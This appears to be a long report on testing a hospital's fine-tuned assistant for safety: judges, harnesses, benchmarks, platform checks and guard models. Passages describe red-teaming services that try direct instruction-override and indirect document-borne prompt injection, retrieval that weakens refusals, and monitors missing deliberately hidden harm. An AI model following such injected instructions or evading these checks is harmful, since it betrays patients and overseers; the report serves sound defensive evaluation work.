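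Data can leave the hospital at several points on this route. The connector is easy to get wrong because example code often points to an outside server. AI Alliance's *Deployment of the Reference Stack Components* links to practice notebooks that run on the user's machine but send every model call to remote services. MLCommons' quick-start guide for ModelBench calls for an account with Together AI, a company that hosts models. Both are reasonable ways to learn the software, but a developer who pastes real notes into the examples sends those notes outside the hospital.

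A judge on another company's servers is a bigger exposure, since it receives every answer. Stored results can expose data too. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), the international network's guidance on automated evaluation, advises testers to keep full logs of inputs and outputs. That is good advice, but the logs of an application test may contain patients' records, and a monitoring service outside the hospital would also receive them. The evaluator may also include code written by strangers, which runs inside the network with access to the answers.

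The hospital can guard against most of this by finishing the downloads first, then running the test on machines with no internet access. Any component that stops working was probably trying to reach an outside service.

### A local judge or a hosted one

Hosted judges include large commercial models that follow a rubric and ready-made services such as Microsoft's evaluators. They can expose private data even when the test prompts use invented patients, because the answers come from a model trained on real letters. The Erlangen model gave its clinic director's name although nobody had mentioned it. A hosted judge would have received that name, and its provider might have kept it for a while.

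Harmful test questions can also breach a provider's terms. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) tested only open-weight models in *RAG-Safety-Bench* to avoid a ban from a commercial provider. However, they used Anthropic's hosted Claude models to write the harmful questions and mark the answers for accuracy, so providers do not always block this kind of work. A hospital would still be unwise to let its release schedule depend on a provider allowing it.

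A local judge can be small enough to fit on one large graphics card. Indira Saravanan and Fraser ran three free guard models: Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma from Google and WildGuard from the research institute Allen AI. The Llama Guard version they used has 8 billion weights, which take up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. With a hosted judge, the owner needs no hardware and pays by the token. Judging 2,000 answers of a few hundred words usually costs a few dollars, so cost is rarely the deciding factor at this scale.

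Accuracy is harder to compare. The three guard models flagged similar shares of the same answers, at 14%, 17% and 20%, but they often flagged different ones. Llama Guard and WildGuard agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.66, while ShieldGemma's agreement with the other two was only 0.47 and 0.48. On questions about fraud, Llama Guard flagged 14.8% of answers, WildGuard 16.2% and ShieldGemma 0.2%. ShieldGemma checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, so fraud mostly falls outside its rules. A hospital worried about forged prescriptions could install it correctly and get a score near zero even if its model helps with forgery. On chemical weapons, ShieldGemma flagged about twice as many answers as Llama Guard.

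As a hosted judge, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with human annotators on 95–96% of 100 sampled answers. But it was comparing each answer with a reference answer, which is easier than judging safety, so this does not show that hosted judges are better at judging safety. A clearer advantage of large general-purpose models is that they can follow the hospital's own rules, such as "mark the letter unsafe if it reports a consent that the notes do not mention", which guard models with fixed categories are poorly suited to do. The hospital can run an open-weight general-purpose model locally for this, though it needs more hardware.

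The sensible setup for this hospital is probably two local guard models with different rules, a larger local model with a medical rubric, and doctors who label a sample of answers, because any judge can make mistakes on a tuned model's unusual answers. A hosted judge makes sense only for answers that someone has already checked for real names and details, and that person could just as well label them during the check.

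### The tools in 2026

Shared harnesses exist because small differences in code change scores. EleutherAI's *Evaluating LLMs* gives this reason for its own harness, adding that results from one codebase rarely carry over to another and that papers often omit the details needed to repeat a test. The harness comes with more than 60 academic benchmarks, mostly of knowledge and reasoning, so the hospital would add its own safety prompts through a configuration file. In the 2026 development version, users install each type of connector separately, so a hospital that loads its weights directly can leave out the connector for commercial services.

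With Unitxt, a library from IBM, contributors describe an evaluator in a declarative file that sets out the data, the wording and the scoring method, and the library runs the evaluation. The AI Alliance points out that users can then run evaluators from many contributors without running the contributors' code.

The AI Alliance's reference stack is mostly a selection of such existing tools. Lm-evaluation-harness runs the tests, unitxt defines them, and Arize Phoenix, an open-source monitoring program, records what happened. An owner can use its existing monitoring program instead of Phoenix. EvalAssist helps people write and refine rubrics for judges. The Alliance accepts that some evaluators will not use unitxt or run on the harness, so an owner has to fit the pieces together or buy an assembled version. Red Hat's *Evaluating AI systems* documents one such version for customers who manage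 the platform themselves, in which a single evaluation job contains both the harness and unitxt.

Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, are alternative harnesses that NAAIMES recommends. Both include many public benchmarks, handle errors and logging, and let testers replace one part of an evaluation without rewriting the rest. They can also support tests in which a model uses tools over several steps, so they are a better starting point than EleutherAI's harness for testing an assistant that can read a calendar or send letters. EleutherAI's harness is convenient for comparing an adapter with its base model.

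### What AILuminate offers a private owner

These tools do not define what counts as harm, but an owner can use AILuminate's 12 hazard categories. Five cover physical harm: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and weapons of indiscriminate effect. Another five cover non-physical harm: nonviolent crimes, hate, privacy, defamation and intellectual property. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice, depend on context, and an owner can leave them out where they do not apply.

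The practice set and the hidden set each have 1,000 prompts per category. Some imitate a naive user who asks directly for something harmful. Others imitate a user who knows a little about AI safety and offers an excuse, such as being a researcher. None imitates an expert attacker who adapts to each reply.

To build the official judge, MLCommons collected several systems' answers to practice prompts. Three people labelled each answer in a sample, and MLCommons used the majority label. It fine-tuned guard models on these labels, then combined the guard models with general-purpose models that follow written instructions. It keeps the exact models and the rule for combining their labels secret. Ghosh and colleagues designed the judge to miss as few unsafe answers as possible, and accept that it therefore flags many safe answers as unsafe.

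The grading scale cancels part of this error, because MLCommons divides a system's score by the score of a reference system that the same judge has marked:

relative score = share of violating answers from the system / share of violating answers from the reference

MLCommons takes the two best-scoring open-weight systems with fewer than 15 billion weights and uses the worse of their two scores as the reference. If the reference system broke the rules in 2% of its answers and the hospital's model in 5%, the relative score would be 2.5 and the grade would be "Fair", which covers scores from 1.5 up to 3. Only "Excellent" has an absolute limit, which is 0.1% of answers breaking the rules.

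MLCommons offers the benchmark in four forms.

| Test | Prompts | Judge | Can it stay inside the hospital? | Can the owner publish the result under MLCommons' name? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200, public | Open, such as Llama Guard | Yes | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000, on request | Open, such as Llama Guard | Yes | No |
| Online practice | 12,000 | MLCommons' private ensemble | No | No |
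| Official | 12,000, hidden | MLCommons' private ensemble | No | Yes |

For the online practice and official tests, MLCommons' cloud service sends prompts to the system one at a time and collects the answers. The weights stay where they are, but the hospital has to give MLCommons a connection to the model, and MLCommons receives everything the model writes. The hospital could record the hidden prompts as they arrive. An enclave like Google DeepMind's is one way to keep both sides' information private.

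MLCommons expects the offline practice test to give broadly the same results as the official test in most circumstances. That expectation needs checking for any unusual tuned model, because open guard models disagree widely with one another. In February 2026 MLCommons (2026) announced a Global Assurance Program, which is to offer practice and official testing as a service, along with a risk label for non-specialists.

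The benchmark has limitations for a hospital, despite its length. Under its rules for specialised advice, judges ignore whether medical advice is correct and check only for a disclaimer. A reply recommending a fatal dose would therefore pass if it included "please consult a professional", and a reply giving the right dose would fail without that line. The safety prompts test single replies, not conversations. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists versions in English, French and Chinese, but not the German version that a German hospital would need.

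MLCommons also requires an owner who advertises a result to keep the system as it was during the test. If the owner adds a new system prompt, it has to present the system as untested. A score for the hospital's model alone is therefore weak evidence of how safe its assistant is.

### Testing the whole application

An application test can use the same harness with a different address. The connector sends each test prompt to the interface behind the chat window, so the prompt goes through the same system prompt, retrieval and filters as a doctor's request. The ready-made connectors may not work, because the application might expect a login, a session number and a patient's file. If they don't work, somebody has to write a new connector.

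UK AISI reported in February 2026 that members of the international network agreed that systems need testing but had not agreed on how to do it. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Singapore's institute has since recommended realistic test environments and measures that cover both the outcome and how the system reached it. An AI Verify Foundation checklist includes four risks: invented information, undesirable content, data disclosure, and vulnerability to adversarial prompts.

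For the hospital, a realistic environment means a separate copy of the application with invented patients in its database. Test accounts should have the same permissions as real users. A tester logged in as a receptionist can then check whether the assistant reveals a psychiatric note that receptionists may not open. The tester can also give one invented patient an allergy to a made-up drug, then run a plain text search for the drug's name in every answer about other patients, which finds direct copying without a judge.

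If the assistant can send letters or book appointments, the test copy needs stand-in tools that record each attempted action without carrying it out. The tester should score these records as well as the text, since an assistant might write "I can't share her address" and still send a letter containing it. If the assistant remembers earlier conversations, refusing one prompt may affect its answer to the next, so the harness should clear the memory between prompts. The hospital can test longer conversations separately.

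Filters can hide weaknesses in the model behind them. Suppose the application blocks 95 of 100 harmful prompts, but the model refuses only 60 when the harness sends them to it directly. The hospital is relying heavily on the filter, and should know that before anyone replaces it. To see where each change in the score comes from, the hospital can run the same prompts on the model alone, then add the system prompt, retrieval and filters one at a time.

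### Retrieved documents can weaken refusals

Retrieval deserves its own test, even when the documents look harmless. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) sent 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models. Each model answered once on its own and once with the top five Wikipedia paragraphs from a standard keyword search. Llama Guard 2 judged the answers. Eight of the models gave far more unsafe answers with retrieval. For the chat version of Llama-3-8B, the unsafe share rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and the number of risk categories with unsafe answers rose from 7 to all 16.

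Bad documents explain only a small part of this. Just 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained harmful answers to the questions. Llama-3-8B answered unsafely 31.5% of the time with those sets and 7.9% of the time with the others, which gives

0.053 × 31.5% + 0.947 × 7.9% ≈ 1.7% + 7.5% = 9.2%

About four-fifths of the unsafe answers came with documents that seemed safe. An and colleagues read a sample and found that models sometimes used harmless facts for harmful purposes. One model used a passage about police tracking vehicles by GPS to give advice on escaping pursuit. Models also added dangerous details from their own knowledge, although they had been instructed to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that a request to summarise sources differs too much from the models' safety training to trigger a refusal.

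Some documents that An and colleagues treated as safe may have contained useful but harmful details, because they counted a document as unsafe only when two judge models both flagged it. Indira Saravanan and Fraser controlled the documents more tightly. They gave five open-weight models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: with no documents, with a document containing the answer, with documents on the same topic that lacked the answer, and with random documents on subjects such as gardening.

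All five models in the later test gave the most unsafe answers when a document contained the answer. The share of harmful questions answered correctly rose from 6.4% without documents to 41.3% with such a document for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 15.9% to 82.9% for Qwen-2.5-7B, though judges did not rate every correct answer unsafe. With documents that were only on topic, three models were about as harmful as they were without documents, or less so. Phi-4 was slightly more harmful, and only Qwen was clearly more harmful. Answers were safest with random documents. The effect that An and colleagues found with harmless documents therefore seems to depend on the model.

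Most of the models in these studies were small and are no longer new. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger commercial model at the time, rose only from 0.3% to about 1% in the earlier test. But hospitals often tune small open-weight models, and their documents contain many dangerous answers, such as the lethal doses listed in a pharmacology handbook. Neither study used such documents, so the hospital has to run the test with its own documents.

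It should also separate refusals made because a request is harmful from those made because the documents lack the information. Models often gave the second reason in the random condition. A judge will rate these replies as safe, but that rating holds only until someone adds a document containing the information.

### What deployers tested in Singapore

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot shows what companies choose to test when they examine whole applications. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the country's infocomm and media authority (IMDA), launched the pilot in February 2025 and matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Each application had to be live or about to go live, and the tester had to come from outside the organisation that built or deployed it.

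The deployers cared most about accuracy and robustness, compliance with rules specific to their use case, and content safety. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025), they rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks, except to check content safety in public-facing applications. Most relied on test data specific to their use case, and many added adversarial testing or simulations to find rare failures.

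The AI Verify Foundation gives two examples. Guardrails AI generated many realistic conversations for Changi Airport's virtual assistant to look for made-up information, toxic content and refusals of harmless requests. Another firm, Resaro, took 100 ordinary queries from Tookitaki, whose application it was testing, then removed values and added wrong numbers and faulty logic. A hospital could do the same to its invented patient notes, for example by leaving out a patient's weight when the dose depends on it.

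Human review and language-model judges were the two most popular ways to score answers, and many participants wanted safeguards around the judges. The organisers said in a statement carried by EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, that human experts had been essential at every stage, from designing tests to interpreting results. The pilot shows what willing companies and their testers did, but it was not designed to measure which tests predicted later failures. Still, it is good evidence that a standard benchmark covers only part of what a deployer needs to know, and that writing the remaining tests requires people who know the work.

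### Making the test repeatable

A score is useful later only if the hospital knows exactly what it tested. For each run, it should record hashes of the base model and the adapter; the versions of the system prompt, document collection, filters, test prompts, judge and harness; and the temperature and other settings. NAAIMES recommends separate logs for the tested model and the judge, with labels that distinguish trial runs from final ones. Even at temperature zero, answers can vary with how the server groups requests, so the hospital still needs to repeat runs when all versions are fixed.

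Owners who host their own models can also degrade them by accident. Compressing the weights to save memory can change a model's behaviour, as can a bug in the serving software or the wrong template for marking where the user's message begins. An owner can check the set-up by first running the untuned base model on a public benchmark. If its score is far from the published one, the set-up may be faulty. Running 20 prompts before an overnight test will catch many simpler faults.

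Rate limits determine how long that test takes. Sending 2,000 prompts five times each makes 10,000 requests, which take nearly three hours at 60 a minute. When requests time out, the harness should retry them and report any that still fail as missing. Otherwise the judge receives empty answers and may well label them safe, so an overloaded server can make the model look safer than it is.

The hospital can then turn the test into a release gate, a rule that stops a new version from reaching doctors until it passes. It should write the conditions before seeing the results. For example, it might block any version that discloses another patient's record and require a doctor to read every answer that changed from a refusal to a harmful reply. The AI Alliance is working on similar testing practices for developers, with "unit benchmarks" for single behaviours, "integration benchmarks" for parts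 working together and "acceptance benchmarks" for the finished product. The hospital can run a short set of tests after every change, including a new adapter, document collection or filter, and the full set before each release.

If developers keep rewriting the system prompt until the assistant passes the test prompts, the score no longer predicts how the assistant will handle new prompts. As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests holding back 20–30% of test items and using them only for the final result.

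### How much zero failures can prove

Suppose the assistant passes all 2,000 final prompts. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded up. For 2,000 tests the limit is 0.15%, or up to 15 failures in 10,000 similar requests. A single failure in the test would raise the limit to about 4.7/n, or 0.24%. To show that a rate is below 0.1%, the hospital would need about 3,000 tests without a failure.

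The tests have to be independent. Asking 500 questions four times each gives fewer than 2,000 independent tests, because a model that refuses a question once will probably refuse it again. It is safer to use n = 500, which gives a limit of 0.6%. Many small variations on one prompt shouldn't be counted as separate tests either.

If the judge catches only a share s of unsafe answers, the upper limit on the failure rate becomes 3/(s × n). With 2,000 clean results, that limit is 0.17% if the judge catches 90% of unsafe answers and 0.75% if it catches 20%.

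The limit also applies only to the kind of prompts the hospital tested. Testing with two thousand polite questions in complete sentences gives little evidence of how the system handles hurried notes full of abbreviations, and none of how it handles a determined attacker.

Outsiders also have to take the hospital's word for such a result. The hospital chose the prompts and the judge. It could have dropped awkward questions, run the test ten times and reported the best score, or tested a different adapter from the one its doctors use. MLCommons does not let owners publish practice results under its name, and the Singapore pilot insisted on outside testers. Showing the logs would help a little, but the hospital produced those too, and they may contain information it cannot share.

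## What do hosting platforms check, and what do they see?

A company that tunes and hosts a model for a customer already has the training data and the weights, so it can test the tuned model without passing either to anyone else. OpenAI and Microsoft both do this automatically, and a customer cannot deploy a model that fails. The customer cannot choose easy prompts or a lenient judge, but it also learns very little about the test.

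The hospital in the earlier examples keeps everything on its own machines. To use a hosted platform, it would have to upload its patient letters. The platform would then store the adapter and, once doctors started using the assistant, process their conversations. The hospital would avoid sharing data with a separate testing company, but only because the host would already have it.

### OpenAI's 13 categories

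An OpenAI customer uploads a file of at least ten example prompts and answers, and OpenAI trains one of its models on them. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company then tests the tuned model for 13 categories of harm. Nine are violence, illicit acts, sexual content, sexual content involving minors, hate, threatening hate, threatening harassment, self-harm instructions, and statements of intent to self-harm. The other four are "advice", "propaganda", "sensitive" data, and "highly-sensitive" data, which OpenAI defines mainly as content that breaks its policies.

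Each category has its own pass threshold. If too many test examples in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which category failed. The customer can look up the category results, add training examples of better behaviour and try again.

The guide doesn't give the thresholds or the number of test prompts, so customers can't work out how often a model that passed might still fail. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI sent 100 prompts in a category and allowed two failures. A model that only just passed might still fail on up to about 6% of similar prompts, at 95% confidence. With 1,000 prompts and the same 2% pass mark, that limit would be about 3%.

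Like MLCommons, OpenAI has good reason to hide its prompts, but MLCommons does publish its grading scale.

The categories are also based on what OpenAI forbids, but a hospital needs to check for more than that. For example, a letter saying that a patient accepted a treatment she had refused doesn't clearly fit any category. OpenAI advises customers to run their own evaluations in addition to its checks.

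### Microsoft's two checks

Microsoft also hosts OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, where customers tune them through Foundry, its service for building AI applications. Microsoft announced its safety checks in May 2024, when it opened GPT-4 to tuning. In a post on Microsoft's blog, *Announcing Fine Tuning for GPT-4, AI Studio Support, and API improvements*, AliciaFrame (2024) explained that customers were worried about removing a model's safeguards by accident. Microsoft also wanted to stop people from removing them on purpose.

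A 2025 version of Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two checks. Before training, software screens the customer's examples for violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate or unfairness. If it finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer gets a message naming the categories of harm. After training, Microsoft simulates conversations with the tuned model and looks for the same four kinds of harm in its answers. If the rate of harmful answers is too high, the customer cannot deploy the model and again learns only the categories. Microsoft does not charge for a training run that fails either check.

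For the hospital, the second check matters more, because harmless letters would pass the first and could still weaken refusals.

Microsoft ran these evaluations in a private workspace for each customer, in the same geography as the customer's Azure OpenAI service. It did not store training data for the evaluation and kept only the verdict, "deployable or not deployable". Microsoft's data privacy documentation from May 2026 still says the service logs only this verdict.

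Keeping so little protects the customer, because the test answers might contain details from the training data. But without those answers, neither the customer nor an auditor could tell from the log whether Microsoft's judge had mislabelled harmless ones, as Llama Guard did.

It is less clear which models the checks cover. The 2025 version listed GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4. By April 2026, Microsoft was warning that fine-tuning risks apply to every Azure OpenAI model customers can tune, but it described the checks as protecting "advanced fine-tuned models" without listing them. Customers cannot change the checks' thresholds, whatever settings they choose for their live content filters.

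Foundry customers can also tune a few open-weight models, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama, according to Microsoft's tuning guide. The description of the checks mentions only Azure OpenAI models. A hospital that tunes a Llama there should ask Microsoft whether the checks apply, and plan its own tests in case they don't.

### What Microsoft can see outside the test

The private workspace protects the evaluation, but Microsoft also stores the customer's uploaded training files and tuned models, and it processes every prompt and answer once the model is in use. It encrypts the stored files and models, and the customer can delete them. Microsoft says that OpenAI and other customers cannot see any of this, and that it does not train general-purpose models on the data without permission.

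The platform's own employees can sometimes see conversations. Monitoring software looks for signs of misuse by customers and may select a sample of prompts and answers for review. AI models review the sample first, and authorised employees review it further where necessary. For services in the European Economic Area, those employees are located there. Approved customers can have human review and the data store used for it switched off, though automated review may continue. A hospital would have good reason to apply, because the sample could include a patient's record.

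Customers can also give up some geographic protection to save money. With the cheaper "Global Standard" deployment, Microsoft may temporarily store a tuned model's weights outside the customer's geography and may process prompts wherever it runs the model. "Global" training copies both the training data and the weights to another region. If an adapter tuned on patient letters counts as personal data under European law, the hospital needs to settle whether these transfers are allowed before it chooses a cheaper option.

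### Testing an application through its endpoint

The automatic checks test only the tuned model. Foundry has a separate service that tests a whole application. The customer starts the test and supplies the application's endpoint, the network address where it receives requests.

As Microsoft described the service in April 2026, a specially tuned GPT-4o attacks the application and a second GPT-4o labels the application's responses. The service tests for hateful or unfair content, sexual content, violence, self-harm, and copyrighted text. It also tries direct attacks, in which the user types something meant to override the application's instructions, and indirect attacks, in which the malicious instruction is in a document or email that the application reads.

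The customer receives the test set with a label for each item and the labelling model's reason for it. Labels for harmful content run from "very low" to "high", while other risks get "true" or "false". The summary score is the defect rate:

defect rate = items above the chosen severity threshold / all items in the test set

The defect rate depends heavily on the threshold. If the labelling model rates 10 of 200 answers "medium" or "high" and another 30 "low", the defect rate is 5% when counting starts at "medium" and 20% when it starts at "low". Here the customer can adjust the threshold, and Microsoft suggests doing so in fields where some content is especially sensitive.

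This service is much easier to examine than the automatic checks. People at the hospital can read the results, mark labels they think are wrong, and give an auditor access to the project. But as with any hosted judge, Microsoft receives the application's answers, even if the application's model runs somewhere else.

Microsoft also offers an AI Red Teaming Agent, which combines these evaluators with PyRIT, the company's open-source attack software. Microsoft says the agent scores each attack together with the answer and reports an attack success rate. According to Microsoft's *Run AI Red Teaming Agent in the cloud*, developers can run the agent on their own machines for early tests, or in the cloud for larger tests and scheduled tests after release. Even a local run may send the answers to Microsoft, because the safety evaluators use language models hosted by the company.

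Amazon lets customers run a narrower test on models in SageMaker, its machine-learning service. AWS's *Toxicity* describes an evaluation for insults, threats, profanity, sexual references and similar language. Customers can use built-in prompts or their own, and start the test from Amazon's web interface or a code library. Because the test checks for offensive language, it would miss a dangerous dose in a politely worded letter.

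### How good are Foundry's labels?

Microsoft compared its automatic labels with human labels on 500 English texts, 250 images generated from text, and 250 items that mixed text and images. People and the labelling model both rated severity from 0 to 7. Microsoft then counted how often the two ratings matched exactly, came within one level of each other, or came within two.

Agreement between the human and automatic labellers was high for sexual content and self-harm, and lower for violence and for hate and unfairness. Microsoft gives no percentages. It attributes part of the difference to the labelling instructions. The automatic labeller's rules were first adapted from the human ones, but the two sets had since diverged. The rules for hate had changed the most.

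An owner cannot learn much from "high" without the percentages. On an eight-level scale, two people choosing levels at random would land within two levels of each other 53% of the time, and within one level 34% of the time. Microsoft acknowledges that easy samples would also raise the match rate. An overall match rate also does not show how many harmful answers the labeller misses.

All the text samples were single-turn and in English. Microsoft says the service works best in English, so a German hospital would need its own doctors to label a sample before relying on the scores. The test for hate and unfairness includes some groups defined by gender, race, ethnicity or nationality, but none defined by disability, sexuality or religion. Microsoft describes its measures of sexual content, violence and self-harm as less developed than the one for hate and unfairness. Customers cannot add their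 own evaluators, such as one for wrong drug doses.

The attacker model, GPT-4o, is also getting old. It came out in 2024, and someone who wants to break the assistant today can use a far stronger model. Microsoft tells customers not to use the service in place of manual attacks designed around their own application and users.

Location can also be an obstacle. In May 2026 Microsoft offered its main hosted safety evaluators and the attack tests in only five Azure regions, two in the United States and one each in Sweden, France and Switzerland. The German hospital could keep the test inside the European Union, but not inside Germany.

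### Verdicts that developers could not explain

Several developers have complained on public forums about the automatic checks. These are individual accounts, and other people cannot examine the models or data behind them.

In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer was tuning GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data into analysis plans. The new model failed OpenAI's safety check. The developer then retrained on an older dataset that had passed, using the same random seed and settings, and that model failed too. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent the problem and that new jobs should work. If the account is right, the verdict changed because of something at OpenAI, and the customer could only find this out by asking.

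OpenAI also screens training files, and customers cannot reliably predict the result with its public moderation tool. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a developer reports that OpenAI refused a file as unsafe, although the public tool had flagged nothing at a very strict setting. The same file had worked with GPT-3.5. Cohen (2024), in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, reported a similar mismatch on Microsoft's platform, where the screen flagged violence.

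*RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025) is the most relevant complaint for a hospital. Microsoft's screen rejected the data Ayala's organisation was using to train a classifier because it contained violence, but the classifier needed the flagged examples. The organisation already had permission to change its live content filters, but this did not help with training. A psychiatric department could have the same problem with letters that describe self-harm. Removing those letters might get the data through the screen but leave a model that handles suicidal patients badly.

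People notice when a platform wrongly blocks a model, but usually not when it wrongly passes one. A fixed set of checks can miss harmful behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden.

### OpenAI is closing its tuning and evaluation services

Owners who rely on OpenAI for tuning and testing will soon need alternatives. The dates below come from an August 2026 version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* and from OpenAI's November update.

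| Date | Planned change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never tuned a model can no longer start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that have not used a tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer create tuning jobs |
| 23 October 2026 | Tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano shut down |
| 31 October 2026 | Existing tests on the Evals platform become read-only |
| 30 November 2026 | The Evals platform shuts down |
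| 6 January 2027 | Remaining customers can no longer create tuning jobs |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, their mini versions and all models tuned from them shut down |

The last two dates leave almost no time to use a new model. A model tuned from GPT-4.1 on 5 January will run for nine days, unless OpenAI agrees to provide dedicated capacity for longer. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna to replace all four models that shut down on 14 January. An owner who moves to it has to test the application again.

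Microsoft is giving its customers more time. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, davevoutila (2026) said that existing customers could keep tuning those two models until at least the end of September 2026 and use the tuned models until 31 March 2027. Tuned GPT-4.1 models can run for a year after Microsoft stops offering GPT-4.1 tuning. An owner could therefore repeat the tuning on GPT-4.1 in Foundry with the same data, but this would produce a new model and Microsoft would have to hold the data.

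Evals let customers run their own tests on OpenAI's platform, separately from the 13-category check. OpenAI now directs these customers to Promptfoo, an open-source testing program. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it was acquiring the company behind Promptfoo.

Moving to Promptfoo means rebuilding each test by hand in a configuration file, with its prompts, model connection, test cases and scoring rules (OpenAI, 2026). Promptfoo then runs on the owner's machine, although it still sends the prompts to any hosted model under test. OpenAI warns that some scores may differ between the two systems and that owners should recheck any language-model judge before relying on it. For the hospital, rechecking the judge would mean another round of labelling by doctors.

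Some owners will probably switch to an open-weight model on their own servers. They will regain control of their data, but no host will automatically test the model before they release it.

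## How do evaluators run on live traffic?

An owner can evaluate real conversations by blocking or by sampling. With blocking, a guard model checks each request or answer before the application passes it on, and can stop it. With sampling, a judge scores some finished conversations, which measures harm without preventing it. Most owners need both, because a blocking guard has to be fast, and slower checks can find some of its mistakes.

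One reason to keep checking a model after release is that it can produce harmful answers too rarely for ordinary tests to detect, yet often enough for users to see them (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, 2026). A model that gives 2,000 harmless answers in testing could still have a failure rate of 0.15%, which would mean 1,500 harmful answers a day in an application that writes a million.

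### Blocking, step by step

Suppose a receptionist asks the hospital's assistant to draft a reply giving a patient's new address to her former husband. The application sends the request to the guard and the model at the same time. If the guard labels the request unsafe, the application stops the model and shows a refusal. Otherwise the model finishes, the guard checks the request and answer together, and the application shows the answer or replaces it. The request check adds little delay because it runs while the model is working, but the answer check can't start until the model has produced some of the answer.

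Microsoft runs a hosted version of this on Azure. Its filters check requests and answers for the same four kinds of harm as its tests of tuned models, with the threshold set to "medium" by default. When a filter blocks something, the application gets an error naming the category. The developer has to turn that error into a clear message so the doctor doesn't think the assistant has crashed.

Even a correct block can make the response worse. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) put a small Llama Guard in front of Llama-3.1-8B and sent it high-risk medical questions. The system's score for helpful, contextual refusals fell from 96.2% to 1.3% because the guard blocked the questions before the model could explain anything. Someone asking about a lethal dose may need a crisis line, so the hospital should either write its standard refusals carefully or let the model answer and check only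 the answer.

### Answers that appear word by word

Many chat windows show an answer while the model is still writing it. The simplest safe approach is to hold the answer back until the guard has checked all of it, but then the user sees no text in the meantime.

The application could instead send the guard the whole answer so far after every 32 tokens. For a 512-token answer, that means 16 checks, and the guard reads

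32 × (1 + 2 + … + 16) = 4,352 tokens

or 8.5 times the length of the answer. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) compares this method with a streaming guard, which labels each new token without rereading the earlier ones. The streaming guard's processing time grew roughly in line with the answer's length, while rechecking became much more expensive for long answers. To avoid false alarms from a single odd token, the streaming guard flags an answer only when two tokens in a row look unsafe or controversial.

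This speed reduces accuracy by about two points on average. The Qwen team had people mark the sentence where each of 813 answers first became unsafe or controversial. The guard first flagged the answer in that same sentence in nearly 86% of cases. The task was harder when the text included the model's reasoning before its answer, and the guard then detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of cases.

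*NExT-Guard* (2026) counts an answer as unsafe if a streaming guard triggers at any point, so false alarms are more likely in long answers. Even a correct flag comes after the user has seen the start of the harmful passage. The hospital's doctors can wait a few seconds for a finished letter, so the hospital has little reason to stream it.

### Conversations and tool calls

The message "And for a child of 20 kilos?" could be about a vaccine or a poison, so a guard model needs the earlier messages as well. Qwen3Guard takes the conversation as input but labels only the latest request or answer.

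Small guards often can't read that much. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) applied a 38-million-weight IBM classifier with a 512-token limit to questions and answers about biology. The software cut off 1,042 of the 1,736 pairs. The classifier screens for hate, abuse and profanity, so it would have been a poor match for dangerous biology even without the token limit. At the chosen thresholds, it blocked 4.4% or 7.7% of legitimate requests, depending on the model, and was no more likely to block the riskier ones.

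Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* describes a small classifier that detects attempts to override a model's instructions. The classifier reads up to 512 tokens at a time, so Meta recommends splitting longer text into segments and scanning them in parallel. This works if the attack falls within one segment, but it can miss an attack spread across segments that each look harmless.

When the assistant can send letters or book appointments, the guard has to check the action before the application carries it out, since nobody can recall a letter once it has been sent. IBM Research's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B* describes a guard, released in April 2026, that compares a tool call with the user's request and the tool's definition. It looks for faults such as a wrong argument name or an invented value. Its balanced accuracy on these faults was 0.79. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty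 calls caught and the share of sound calls passed, so guessing scores 0.5.)

A well-formed call can still send an address to the wrong person. Here, a fixed rule that lets the assistant write only to addresses in the patient's own record would be more reliable than a guard.

### Guard models that an owner can run

The table compares guard models from five families with GLiGuard, a much smaller guard from the company Fastino Labs. The usual accuracy measure is F1:

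F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged items that are unsafe, and recall is another name for sensitivity.

The scores for requests come from a public moderation set released by OpenAI, and the scores for answers are averages across four other public sets. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) measured the delays on one A100 graphics card with 512-token texts. The gpt-oss-safeguard score comes from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025).

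| Guard model | Weights | What it labels | F1, requests | F1, answers | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | Its own list of hazards, in text and images | 73.5 | 70.8 | – |
| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | Four kinds of harm | 80.5 | 66.5 | 186 ms |
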